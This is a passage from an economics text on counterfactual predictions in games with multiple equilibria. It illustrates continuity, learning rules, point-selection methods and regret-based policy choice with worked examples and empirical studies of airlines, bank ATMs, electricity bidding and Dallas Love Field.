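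When F is curved, the linear forecast's error grows roughly with the square of the change in t. For large changes, Aguirregabiria suggests starting from the linear forecast and applying F repeatedly at the new parameters until the numbers stop changing. This finds the target equilibrium if the forecast is close enough to it and the equilibrium is stable, meaning that iteration returns to it from any nearby point.

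### An app that people adopt if others do

Suppose people are deciding whether to use a payment app that becomes more useful as more people use it. If a share p of the population adopts it and the government pays a subsidy s, each person's gain from adopting is -3 + 6p + s plus a personal shock. With a standard distribution for the shocks, the share that adopts solves

p = logistic(-3 + 6p + s),

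where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Without a subsidy, the solutions to this equation are 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929. The middle one is unstable. If slightly more than half of the population adopts, others follow until adoption reaches 0.929, and if slightly less than half does, adoption falls to 0.071.

Suppose the app is in the low equilibrium. There, dF/ds = p(1 - p) = 0.0657 and dF/dp = 6p(1 - p) = 0.394, so

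dp/ds = 0.0657/(1 - 0.394) = 0.108.

For a subsidy of 0.3, the linear forecast is 0.071 + 0.3 × 0.108 = 0.103, and the exact value is 0.124. Starting from 0.103, the first iteration gives 0.111, the second gives 0.116, and later ones approach 0.124. Another stable equilibrium exists at this subsidy, with 95.4 percent of people using the app, but the continuity assumption excludes it because usage would have to jump to reach it.

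The linear forecast gets worse as the subsidy grows.

| Subsidy s | Linear forecast from s = 0 | Low equilibrium | 1 - dF/dp | dp/ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.606 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.543 | 0.140 |
| 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.463 | 0.194 |
| 0.3 | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| 0.4 | 0.114 | 0.176 | 0.131 | 1.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.077 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | none | – | – |

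### When the equilibrium disappears

As the subsidy s rises, the low and middle equilibria move toward each other. They are at 0.124 and 0.338 when s is 0.3, and at 0.190 and 0.234 when s is 0.41. They meet at 0.211 when s reaches 0.415, and neither exists at higher subsidies. At s = 0.5, the linear forecast is still low, at 0.125, but the only remaining equilibrium is 0.964.

Aguirregabiria's assumption requires that the type of equilibrium the players are in doesn't disappear as the game changes, so it fails here. Iterating from 0.125 leads to 0.964, which is the right answer because no other equilibrium remains. But an analyst who looked only at the final number might not notice that the assumption had failed. If several equilibria remained after the break, continuity would give no reason to prefer the one the iteration reached.

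The warning sign in the table is 1 - dF/dp approaching zero. The low equilibrium disappears when this value reaches zero, because the formula for dp/ds then divides by zero. Just before that, each new user attracts almost one more, so a tiny increase in the subsidy has a large effect. The value is 0.606 at s = 0, which gives little indication of a break at s = 0.415, so the analyst has to use path-following and recompute the derivatives at each step to detect it. Iteration also slows near the break. Each round removes about 35 percent of the remaining error at s = 0.3, but only 13 percent at s = 0.4.

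With several players, the warning sign is that I - dF/dP becomes singular, so it no longer has an inverse. Suppose a small change in player 2's behavior changes player 1's by a times as much, and a small change in player 1's changes player 2's by b times as much. With only these two players, the determinant of I - dF/dP is 1 - ab, which is zero when, for example, a is 0.5 and b is 2. Someone who checked only player 1's response would miss this.

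Near a break, small errors in the estimated payoffs can change the prediction a lot. If the constant in the adoption equation is -3.1 instead of -3, the low equilibrium exists until s = 0.515, so a subsidy of 0.5 raises adoption only to 17.6 percent. With a constant of -3, the same subsidy raises it to 96.4 percent. Without a subsidy, adoption is 6.1 percent with the first constant and 7.1 percent with the second. A survey would need about 2,600 people to distinguish these two rates at two standard errors, even if the analyst knew the coefficient of 6 exactly.

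Breaks like this could matter in practice because estimated models can have several equilibria over a wide range of conditions. *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* estimates a model of smoking among teenagers. Multiple equilibria are pervasive at the estimated parameters, and equilibrium selection accounts for about 15 percent of the smoking in the data.

### After the subsidy ends

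When the government removes a subsidy of 0.5, adoption falls only from 96.4 to 92.9 percent, because the high equilibrium also exists without a subsidy. The government would have to charge users more than 0.415 to bring adoption back down. A temporary subsidy of 0.5 can therefore raise adoption permanently to 92.9 percent, while a permanent subsidy of 0.4 raises it only to 17.6 percent.

The temporary subsidy has to last long enough to push adoption past the middle equilibrium at 50 percent. Suppose people respond each month to the share that used the app in the previous month. With the subsidy, adoption rises from 7.1 percent to 19.0 percent after five months, 26.9 percent after ten, 49.9 percent after 15 and 62.1 percent after 16. If the subsidy stops after 15 months, adoption slowly falls back to 7.1 percent, but if it lasts one month longer, adoption continues to rise to 92.9 percent.

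An evaluator measuring adoption after five months would therefore find a modest effect and might wrongly conclude that adoption was approaching a new low equilibrium. Adoption grows most slowly when it is around 20 percent, close to where the low equilibrium disappeared. To recognize that adoption will eventually accelerate, the evaluator needs the payoff estimates as well as the early data.

### Hubs in the US airline industry

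Aguirregabiria and Ho (2009), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly Game of the US Airline Industry*, used continuity to ask why airlines concentrate their flights at hubs. They used data from 2004 to estimate a dynamic game in which 22 airlines decide each quarter which of 1,485 city pairs to connect. In their estimates, starting a route costs an airline $536,000 if it has no other connections from the two cities, but only $73,000 if it already has connections to 50 cities. They then removed possible reasons for hubs from the model, one at a time.

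One of these reasons is entry deterrence. An airline that leaves a route from its hub also loses the passengers who would have connected there to other flights. It may therefore keep flying a route that loses money on its own, and rivals who know this may stay away. Aguirregabiria and Ho removed this motive by having the manager of each route consider only the profit from nonstop passengers.

The matrix I - dF/dP in Aguirregabiria and Ho's game is far too large to invert, with about 130 million rows and as many columns, so they approximated each player's response separately. This approximation leaves out players' responses to each other, so the linear forecast captures only the direct effect of the changed payoffs. In the app example, the same approximation would predict adoption of 0.090 at s = 0.3, compared with 0.103 for the full linear forecast and 0.124 for the exact value. Aguirregabiria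 and Ho restored the omitted responses by iterating from the linear forecast.

The next table gives the percentage of an airline's direct connections that involve one of its two main hubs, in the data and in two of the four experiments.

| Airline | Data | Connections don't lower entry costs: linear | Same, iterated | No entry deterrence: linear | Same, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 18.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
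| American | 42.0 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 29.8 | 24.5 |
| Delta | 48.0 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Continental | 68.3 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 43.0 | 42.8 |
| Northwest | 49.2 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 26.6 | 23.2 |

Lower entry costs at hubs explain more than half of the concentration for every airline in the table. Entry deterrence also matters a lot for Delta and Northwest, but hardly at all for Southwest. The linear and iterated forecasts differ by at most 5.3 percentage points across the experiments.

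This agreement suggests that the approximation error is small. It is weaker evidence for continuity, because the iteration starts from the linear forecast and both methods assume that airlines stay in the same type of equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and Ho describe their experiments as far from marginal changes. Reducing the effect of hubs on entry costs to zero in small steps would be a better check, since the original equilibrium might disappear along the way.

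### What continuity assumes about behavior

Continuity fits players who keep doing roughly what they did before, but some reasonable selection rules violate it. Suppose two firms with v at 0.4 and 0.7 always leave a market to the one that would earn more. If the government gradually raises a subsidy for firm 1 only, firm 2 stays in the market until the subsidy reaches 0.3, when firm 1 replaces it. Both equilibria exist on either side of that point, so the jump comes entirely from the selection rule.

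Unlike the invariance condition, continuity doesn't require data from markets that already have the new policy, but it does require payoff estimates and a smooth path from the old game to the new one. A merger or the arrival of a new firm may not provide such a path. The analyst can sometimes create one, for example by giving a new firm entry costs so high that it never enters and then gradually lowering them. But the actual firm doesn't arrive gradually, so the incumbents may not behave as if it did.

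Aguirregabiria shows that choosing the new equilibrium closest to the old one can violate continuity. For example, suppose adoption, p, satisfies p = logistic(-b/2 + bp), where b measures how much people care about what others do. When b is 4.2, the highest equilibrium is 0.685. When b is 6, the equilibria are again 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929. The closest to 0.685 is 0.5, but the highest equilibrium moves continuously from 0.685 to 0.929 as b rises gradually from 4.2 to 6.

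The linear forecast can also be badly wrong when the old equilibrium is close to a break. If the app starts in the low equilibrium with a subsidy of 0.4, the formula predicts that removing the subsidy will reduce adoption to minus 27 percent, which is impossible. Adoption actually falls to 7.1 percent. The forecast is wrong because the slope of 1.10 applies only near s = 0.4. Iterating from this forecast corrects the error in this case.

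Pooling data from different markets can cause a less obvious error. Aguirregabiria and Ho assume that their data come from a single equilibrium. Suppose instead that half of all towns are at 7.1 percent adoption and half at 92.9 percent. The average is 50 percent, which also solves the equation without a subsidy, so the analyst might mistake it for the equilibrium in every town. At 50 percent, 1 - dF/dp is -0.5, so the linear forecast is for a subsidy of 0.3 to reduce adoption to 35 percent. The subsidy would actually raise average adoption to 53.9 percent, because adoption would rise in both groups. An analyst with data for each town could avoid this mistake by plotting the adoption rates.

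### Letting a learning process choose

Unlike the continuity approach, which follows a path of equilibria, learning models describe what players do when they are not in equilibrium, so we can still use them to predict behavior after the old equilibrium has disappeared. In NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, the economist Ariel Pakes argues that a realistic model of how firms react to a change could indicate which equilibria are more likely. In the general formula for predictions, the learning process would provide the selection probabilities s, which payoffs don't determine.

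Players may respond to what the others did last time, as in the earlier example of two firms with v at 0.4 and 0.7. Under another rule, fictitious play, they expect the others to choose each action as often as they have in the past. The choice between these rules can change the outcome even in a very small game.

When those two firms started outside the market and responded to last year's actions, they entered and left together forever. Under fictitious play, both also enter in the first year, because neither has ever seen the other in the market. After that year, each has seen its rival enter in half of the years observed. Firm 1 enters only if it expects firm 2 to do so less than 40 percent of the time, so it leaves. Firm 2's limit is 70 percent, so it stays. Firm 1 then sees its rival in the market in a growing share of years and never returns. But if firm 1 was originally the sole entrant,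 it remains so under fictitious play.

### Bank machines in Pittsfield

Lee and Pakes (2009), in *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting*, examined how much these choices matter in a game with estimated payoffs. They studied cash machines outside the banks' branches in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, using Joy Ishii's estimates of how the number of machines affects each bank's customers, interest rates and profits. They imagined that two of the town's eight banks merged while the cost of running a machine changed unexpectedly.

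Just after the merger, the seven remaining banks had 9, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1 machines, 14 in total. Lee and Pakes first checked all 170,544 ways of allocating up to 15 machines among the seven banks for equilibria, using four different average cost shocks. There were three equilibria when the average shock was $20,000 or $15,000 per machine, two when it was $10,000, and one when it was zero. The original allocation was not an equilibrium in any of these cases.

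For a given cost, no bank's number of machines differed by more than one between equilibria, and the total differed by at most two. The merged bank always ended up with four or five machines, down from nine just after the merger. Listing the equilibria therefore gave useful bounds, since the town had between 10 and 12 machines in every case.

Lee and Pakes attribute the small number of equilibria partly to differences in the banks' branches and amenities. If the seven banks were identical, any equilibrium in which two banks had four machines each, two had one each and three had none would still be an equilibrium if the banks swapped places, so there would be at least 210 such equilibria. An analyst who leaves out real differences between firms may therefore find far more equilibria than the market has.

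They then simulated how the banks would get from the original allocation to an equilibrium. In every period, each bank received a new cost shock, estimated its average cost from the shocks it had received since the merger, and chose its number of machines. Under one rule, banks responded to their competitors' choices in the previous period, and under the other they used fictitious play based on all choices since the merger. Each simulation stopped when the allocation had stayed the same for 50 periods. Lee and Pakes ran 1,000 simulations with the first rule and 100 with the second for each of 12 combinations of average cost and variability.

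The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended in each equilibrium. "High" means the standard deviation of the cost shocks equaled their average, and "low" means it was a quarter of their average. The published percentages don't always sum to 100.

| Average shock | Machines at each bank | Total | Last period, high | Last period, low | Fictitious play, high | Fictitious play, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
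| $20,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 89 | 82 | 47 | 41 |
| $20,000 | 5, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 34 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| $15,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 11 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $15,000 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| $15,000 | 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | 33 | 97 | 90 | 100 |

At $10,000, at least 94 percent of simulations ended in the equilibrium with 12 machines under either rule.

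The learning rule affects which equilibrium the banks reach. With an average shock of $15,000 and high variability, a third of simulations reach the equilibrium with 12 machines under one rule, and nine tenths do under the other. The variability of costs also affects the outcome, even though the equilibria depend only on average costs. If banks respond to the previous period, reducing the variability raises the share of simulations ending with 12 machines from 33 to 97 percent. An analyst who estimated average costs accurately but guessed their variability could get the selection probabilities badly wrong.

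These differences matter less for the total number of machines. In the case with $15,000 and high variability, the average total is 11.3 under the first rule and 11.9 under fictitious play. The list of equilibria had already shown that the total would be 11 or 12. The learning models are more useful for predicting which bank will have an additional machine, but those predictions depend more on the learning rule.

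Fictitious play tended to lead to more machines, partly because it gives more weight to the early periods, when the banks still had many machines. The tendency was weaker but still present when Lee and Pakes started with fewer machines, so the starting point explains only part of it. In one case, two banks kept alternately adding and removing a machine in up to about 2 percent of simulations of the first rule, much as the two firms above enter and leave together. Such cycles might stop if the banks decided at different times, but Lee and Pakes didn't vary the order of moves.

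### Learning to bid in a new electricity market

Lee and Pakes could not say which learning rule was more realistic because there was little evidence from real markets. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) later provided some in *Just starting out*, a study of a British market in which the grid operator, National Grid, pays power stations to stand ready to adjust their output at short notice. This helps it keep the frequency of the electricity supply close to 50 hertz.

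Until November 2005, power stations had to provide the service at a fixed price of about £1.7 per megawatt-hour. After that, they could submit a new price bid every month. The owners knew their costs and roughly how much of the service National Grid would buy, but not how their rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would react to prices. They could learn about both because National Grid published all past bids and the amounts it had bought from each station.

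For the first 16 months, firms bid very differently from each other and often changed their bids by £1 to £3. The average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2. Drax, the largest seller, hired a trader for this market in 2006. From March 2007 to May 2009, competition brought the price down to £4.8, and bids became more similar. After that the price stayed between £4.3 and £5.1. Demand and the set of sellers were fairly stable until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute most of the earlier changes to learning.

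They compared several models of how firms bid during the second and third phases. In the learning models, firms used fictitious play with different weights on recent months. In some versions, firms also estimated National Grid's sensitivity to price from the data available at the time. The next table gives the average error in the predicted price, in pounds per megawatt-hour. The "chained" forecasts start in March 2007 and use the model's own earlier predictions instead of the bids firms actually made.

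| Model | 2007–2009, one month ahead | 2007–2009, chained | 2009–2011, one month ahead | 2009–2011, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to last month's bids, price sensitivity known | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Response to last month's bids, price sensitivity learned | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| More weight on recent months, price sensitivity learned | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Equal weight on all months, price sensitivity learned | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
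| Nash equilibrium, price sensitivity known | 0.53 | – | 0.17 | – |

During the second phase, models in which firms paid most attention to recent bids predicted the price considerably better than Nash equilibrium did. It is hard to tell from the data whether firms looked only at the previous month or also gave some weight to earlier ones. By the third phase, the best learning models and Nash equilibrium were almost equally accurate. The learning models had converged to roughly the equilibrium price, although in theory fictitious play isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

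The chained forecasts are the most relevant for policy, because an analyst predicting the effects of a new rule can't observe next year's bids. But even these use information that nobody had in March 2007. Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the stations' costs from bids made after mid-2009, assuming that firms had stopped making systematic mistakes by then. They also left out the first 16 months, when some firms experimented in ways that none of their models could explain. A forecast made when the market opened would have had to predict those months too.

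The study is evidence about how firms learn, but not about how they select among several equilibria. Doraszelski and colleagues searched for equilibria from many starting points and found only one, so all the learning models that converged reached the same equilibrium. A rule that accurately predicts how firms approach a single equilibrium may still predict the wrong one in a market with several equilibria, like Pittsfield's.

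Convergence took about three and a half years, or 42 rounds of monthly bids. It may have been slow partly because mistakes cost firms little. The ten largest firms' bids were typically 15 to 20 percent away from what would have been best in hindsight, but this cost them only 0.5 to 8.2 percent of profits. If firms need a similar number of rounds in a market where they decide once a year, they may not reach an equilibrium before conditions change again. But that number may not carry over, since a retailer has more reason to think carefully about a new store than a power company has about one month's bid.

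A learning model that starts from current behavior is therefore often a better basis for predicting the first years after a policy change than an equilibrium of the new game. To predict where the players will end up, an analyst should run several learning rules and vary the starting point, the order of moves and the size of the shocks. If all the runs lead to the same equilibrium, as nearly all of Lee and Pakes's simulations did at $10,000, the analyst has good reason to expect it. If the runs lead to different equilibria, the frequencies from any single rule depend too much on that rule to replace the bounds.

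## Choosing one prediction or policy from a set

An analyst may have to supply a single number even when the bounds are wide and learning rules give different predictions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills before the US Congress, is expected to give one figure per bill. In slides for Brookings (2014), the economist Charles Manski suggested that it report a low and a high figure instead. If accounting required a single figure, the CBO could use a fixed convention to choose one within the range. Manski writes in a column for VoxEU that a former CBO director expected Congress to be highly displeased with ranges. He also repeats a story that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist to give him a number rather than a range.

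The data don't determine a single prediction, even when the analyst needs one. When the government pays 0.5 to firm 2 only, for example, firm 1's probability of entry can be anywhere from 38.9 to 50 percent, depending on L', its share of the disputed markets. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) separates decisions under uncertainty, where enough data would determine the answer, from decisions under ambiguity, where even unlimited data would leave several answers. Choosing L' is a decision under ambiguity, and it depends on which errors the analyst most wants to avoid.

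### Four ways to choose a number

Jun and Pinkse compare four methods: the midpoint of the bounds, a prior based on the Dirichlet distribution, maximum entropy, and minimax with an entropy constraint. Simple versions of all four can be applied to the subsidy for firm 2. With pure strategies, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 1/18 |
| Only firm 1 enters | (4 + 2L')/18 |
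| Only firm 2 enters | (10 - 2L')/18 |
| Both enter | 3/18 |

The **midpoint** prediction is (lower bound + upper bound)/2, or 44.4 percent for firm 1's entry. It can be wrong by at most 5.6 percentage points, and any other number could be wrong by more. But midpoints for different outcomes may be inconsistent with each other. If any of three firms could be the sole entrant in a market, each firm's probability lies between 0 and 1, so the three midpoints add up to 1.5, although the probabilities must add up to 1.

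The midpoint can also be a value that hardly ever occurs. Without a subsidy, the payment app's stable equilibria are at 7.1 and 92.9 percent adoption, so the midpoint is 50 percent, which has a squared error of 0.184 whichever equilibrium occurs. Guessing one of the two equilibria at random gives an average squared error of 0.368 if each is equally likely. The midpoint scores better even though it is never right. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the same point about climate models. Algebra guarantees that the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average, so its better score is not evidence that it is close to the truth.

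**Dirichlet prior.** A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a list of probabilities that sum to 1. If equilibrium k has weight αₖ, the density of the selection probabilities is proportional to the product of sₖ^(αₖ - 1), and the predicted probability of equilibrium k is

αₖ / Σ αⱼ.

Equal weights for the two firms give L' = 0.5 and the same 44.4 percent as the midpoint. If firm 2's weight is three times firm 1's, L' is 0.25 and firm 1's predicted entry is 41.7 percent.

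Data on the old game can't correct these weights unless the analyst assumes that past selection is informative about the new game. The size of the weights also determines how confident the analyst appears. Raising both weights from 1 to 100 narrows the central 95 percent range for L' from 0.025 to 0.975 down to about 0.43 to 0.57, although the analyst has learned nothing more about the firms.

**Maximum entropy.** Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. The method chooses the distribution p in the identified set that maximizes

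H(p) = -Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy is higher when probabilities are more equal. Firm 2 is already the sole entrant more often than firm 1, so the method assigns every disputed market to firm 1. This makes L' equal to 1 and firm 1's predicted entry rate 50 percent.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a reason for using this distribution. Under general conditions, it minimizes the largest possible expected log loss, where a forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. In the example, the largest expected loss is 1.186 for the maximum-entropy forecast and 1.194 for an even split of disputed markets. The advantage is small, and the maximum-entropy forecast has the lower expected loss only if firm 1 gets more than about three quarters of those markets. Grünwald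 and Dawid don't take a side on whether to use the method, but they caution that minimax methods have problems of their own and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence.

The prediction also depends on which distribution's entropy the analyst maximizes, so two analysts could both report using maximum entropy and give different numbers. Maximizing entropy separately within each disputed market, where either firm might enter, gives an even split and a prediction of 44.4 percent.

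**Minimax with an entropy constraint.** This method ignores distributions that make the outcome too predictable, and then chooses the forecast q with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimize over q the maximum of loss(p, q) over all p in the identified set with H(p) ≥ h.

Suppose the loss is the absolute error in firm 1's probability of entry, and h is the entropy that results from an even split. L' can then be anything from 0.5 to 1, so the method chooses 0.75 and predicts 47.2 percent. The method's weakness is that h has no natural value. As h rises, the prediction moves from the midpoint to the maximum-entropy forecast.

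| Method | L' | Firm 1's predicted entry | Change from 50 percent before the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 44.4% | -5.6 points |
| Dirichlet, equal weights | 0.5 | 44.4% | -5.6 points |
| Dirichlet, triple weight on firm 2 | 0.25 | 41.7% | -8.3 points |
| Minimax, entropy at least that of an even split | 0.75 | 47.2% | -2.8 points |
| Maximum entropy over outcomes | 1 | 50.0% | none |

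Jun and Pinkse conclude that, on balance, maximum entropy is "the least of several evils". Pinkse and Jun (2016) had reached the same conclusion in a seminar abstract that compared three of the methods, omitting the entropy-constrained minimax.

The example shows why even a supporter of the method might not go further than that. Maximum entropy gives probabilities that sum to 1, and it needs neither prior weights nor a threshold. But here it predicts that subsidizing firm 2 won't affect how often firm 1 enters, and the only basis for this prediction is that giving firm 1 the disputed markets makes the four outcomes more equally likely. Firms have no reason to even out those probabilities. Any knowledge of who tends to win disputed markets, such as that incumbents usually do, is a better basis for a prediction.

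Whatever the method, readers can misuse the result if they treat it as a description of each firm's strategy. *A Predictive Theory of Games* shows that a forecast that averages over several equilibria is generally not an equilibrium. Suppose two firms never enter the same disputed market, and each is the sole entrant in half of them. A reader who multiplied the two 50 percent entry rates would wrongly predict that both firms enter a quarter of these markets.

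### Preferring payoffs that make selection matter less

With these methods, the analyst takes the payoffs as given and chooses among selection rules. When many payoff values fit the data, the analyst can also choose among those values. In *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, Canen and Song (2019) propose keeping the values whose predictions change least when the selection rule changes slightly.

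They divide the parameters into those of interest, β, such as the effect of competition, and nuisance parameters, γ, such as the effect of market size. For each β, they choose the γ that fits the data and minimizes

Q(β, γ) = average over w and g of [outcome in equilibrium g at w - average outcome over the equilibria at w]²,

where w is drawn from the counterfactual game and each g gets equal weight. The choice doesn't depend on the selection rule the analyst starts from or on the size of the change considered, because predictions are linear in the selection probabilities.

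In a two-firm entry game with pure strategies, Q is a quarter of the probability that a market is in the multiplicity region. The refinement therefore selects nuisance parameters that put few markets in that region after the policy. If one γ puts 1/9 of markets there and another puts 1/18, the refinement selects the second, and the range for firm 1's entry is half as wide as under the first.

Canen and Song warn that the smaller set doesn't represent what the data have established. In Jovanovic's example, an analyst who treated θ as a nuisance parameter and applied the same criterion would choose 0.5, the lowest value that fits the data, because it leaves the fewest pairs with two equilibria. The analyst would then predict that the participation campaign has no effect, even though higher values of θ fit the data just as well and imply that it does have an effect.

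Their simulations and application use a wage model rather than a game. The data are top-coded, so they record wages above a limit only as exceeding that limit. In the simulations, predictions from the refined set varied less than those from the full set, often by at least 30 percent. This held even when the true parameters lay outside the refined set, but some predictions from the full set were then more accurate.

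The application estimates how much a year of college raises the wages of young white Americans. With 5 percent of wages top-coded, the full set includes returns close to zero and close to 25 percent, while the refined set runs from 3 to 11 percent. Canen and Song argue from this against expensive policies to expand enrollment if they would need higher returns to pay off. Their conclusion is too strong if the planner cares about the true return rather than stability, because the data are still consistent with returns above 11 percent. The refined set is more useful alongside the full set, to check whether a conclusion depends on parameter values that make selection especially important.

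### Choosing a policy without knowing the equilibrium

A planner may not need to predict a policy's outcome before choosing it. Suppose firms can reach either a good equilibrium, in which they invest, or a bad one, in which each holds back because it expects the others to. The status quo yields 5 in both equilibria. Policy A yields 10 in the good equilibrium and 2 in the bad one, and policy B yields 8 in the good one and 4 in the bad one. No policy is at least as good as another in both equilibria, so the planner needs a further criterion to rule any of them out.

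Manski describes three common criteria. Let W(c, e) be the welfare from policy c in equilibrium e.

- Maximin chooses the policy with the highest value of min over e of W(c, e), its worst outcome.
- Minimax regret chooses the policy with the lowest value of max over e of [max over d of W(d, e) - W(c, e)]. The term in brackets is regret, the difference between what the best policy d would have achieved in that equilibrium and what c achieves.
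- Expected value chooses the policy with the highest average welfare, using the planner's probability for each equilibrium.

In the table, p is the probability of the good equilibrium.

| Policy | Good | Bad | Worst outcome | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 + 8p |
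| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 4p |

Maximin selects the status quo, and minimax regret selects B. Expected value selects A if p is above one half, B if p is between one quarter and one half, and the status quo if p is below one quarter.

Maximin protects the planner from the bad equilibrium but gives no weight to the good one, so it would keep the status quo even if A yielded 1,000 in the good equilibrium. Russell (2020), in *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies*, applies maximin to models that don't determine a single outcome, including one in which players choose simultaneously. He gives conditions under which a rule based on a sample will, with high probability, come close to the best achievable worst case.

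Minimax regret does take large gains into account, but its ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available. If the planner could also choose a policy C that yields 14 or 0, the largest regrets would be 9 for the status quo, 4 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. Adding C would therefore make the planner switch from B to A, even though the planner would not choose C itself.

Expected value avoids this problem but needs a value for p. A learning model could provide one, but the result can depend heavily on the learning rule, as it did in Pittsfield. Here, an estimate of 33 percent would favor B, while 90 percent would favor A.

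### Does the same kind of equilibrium follow either policy?

The regrets in the table compare A in the good equilibrium with B in the good equilibrium. This assumes that firms that would coordinate well under one policy would also do so under the other. The assumption is plausible if the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other, but less so if announcing a policy changes what they expect or if one policy is familiar and the other is new.

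If the equilibrium can differ by policy, the planner also has to compare A in its bad equilibrium with B in its good one, which gives A a regret of 8 - 2 = 6. B's largest regret is also 6, because A might have yielded 10 when B yields 4. The status quo's largest regret is still 5, so a planner who minimizes maximum regret now keeps the status quo. Manski's illustration of regret also lets outcomes vary separately by policy.

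The assumption also affects expected value. If the good equilibrium has probability 0.6 under A and 0.9 under B, A yields 6.8 on average and B yields 7.6, so B is better even though A's good equilibrium is more likely than not. The maximin choice doesn't change, because maximin doesn't involve comparing policies within an equilibrium. A policy that removes the bad equilibrium would avoid the problem, but no policy in the table does that.

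Manski also considers dividing a population between two treatments to limit the largest regret. If the government can apply different policies in different towns, and all towns reach the same kind of equilibrium, it could use B in three quarters of towns and A in the rest. Average welfare would be 8.5 in the good equilibrium and 3.5 in the bad one. Regret would be 1.5 in both, while the largest regret from using B everywhere is 2. This works only if one town's policy doesn't affect behavior in another, but it would if the same chains competed in both towns and planned their stores together.

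Even after a planner has chosen a criterion, sampling error can leave more than one recommendation possible. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, when the range of possible welfare differences is large enough relative to sampling error, infinitely many rules can minimize the largest regret. Two of these rules may recommend different policies from the same data. Planners who use several prior distributions must also choose whether to assess rules before or after seeing the data, because *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that the two approaches generally give different answers. The analyst should therefore report the exact rule, not just the criterion.

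### Reporting the set, the choice or both

Manski argues for reporting sets partly on the grounds that society decides what counts as welfare, while researchers establish which outcomes are possible. A planner who fears the bad equilibrium and one who hopes for the good one can then use the same research. Manski also argues that scientists should be honest about what they don't know if they want the public to trust their findings.

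Reporting only one number also makes it easy for interested parties to choose the method that suits them. Firm 2 could cite the maximum-entropy forecast as proof that its subsidy does not harm firm 1, while firm 1 could cite the lower bound and claim a loss of 11.1 percentage points. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) concludes that reporting unsupported certainty is appealing in certain limited contexts at most.

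One reason for the analyst to choose a number or policy is that someone else will usually have to if the analyst doesn't. A minister who receives only a range may take the midpoint without realizing that it assumes an even split of disputed markets. The analyst knows the market better and can often defend a more informative assumption. Koh acknowledges that his sets of predictions may be too large and calls for reasonable ways to narrow them.

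A point prediction does little harm if the analyst reports it with the full set and explains how it was chosen. For the subsidy to firm 2, the report could give a range of 38.9 to 50 percent for firm 1's entry and a central forecast of 44.4 percent, which assumes that the firms split disputed markets evenly. It should add that firm 1's entry would not fall if it won all of those markets, and would fall by twice the forecast amount if it won none. For the three policies, the analyst could recommend B on the basis of minimax regret, assuming that the same kind of equilibrium follows whichever policy is chosen. The analyst should also tell the planner that minimax regret favors the status quo without this assumption, and that expected value favors A under the assumption if the good equilibrium is more likely than the bad one.

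## How predictions have fared in markets and experiments

An analyst can check a prediction about a policy only if a government later adopts that policy. Congress made such a check possible by repealing the Wright Amendment, which it had passed in 1979 to help Dallas/Fort Worth airport grow by restricting flights from the older Dallas Love Field. Airlines could fly from Love Field only to Texas and some nearby states, and they couldn't sell tickets for onward travel beyond them. A law passed in October 2006 allowed connecting flights to other states immediately and set full repeal for 2014.

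### Forecasts for Dallas Love Field

Ciliberto and Tamer published their predictions five years before the full repeal of the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field. Their entry game had six players: American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers. They estimated it from 2,742 US routes and counted an airline as serving a route even if its passengers had to change planes. They made no assumption about which equilibrium would occur when several were possible. They simulated all 93 routes from Love Field with and without the law, and reported a maximum increase in entry for each airline.

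Canen and Song later compared these figures with actual entry in 2015 on 81 routes that the law had restricted. They also made two forecasts from the same pre-repeal data, using their result that outcomes in comparable markets can predict the effect of a policy. The table shows the change in the share of routes that each airline serves.

| Airline | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Canen and Song, linear | Canen and Song, nonparametric | Actual change by 2015 |
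|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.463 | -0.030 | 0.128 | -0.04 |
| Delta | 0.499 | -0.023 | 0.174 | 0.46 |
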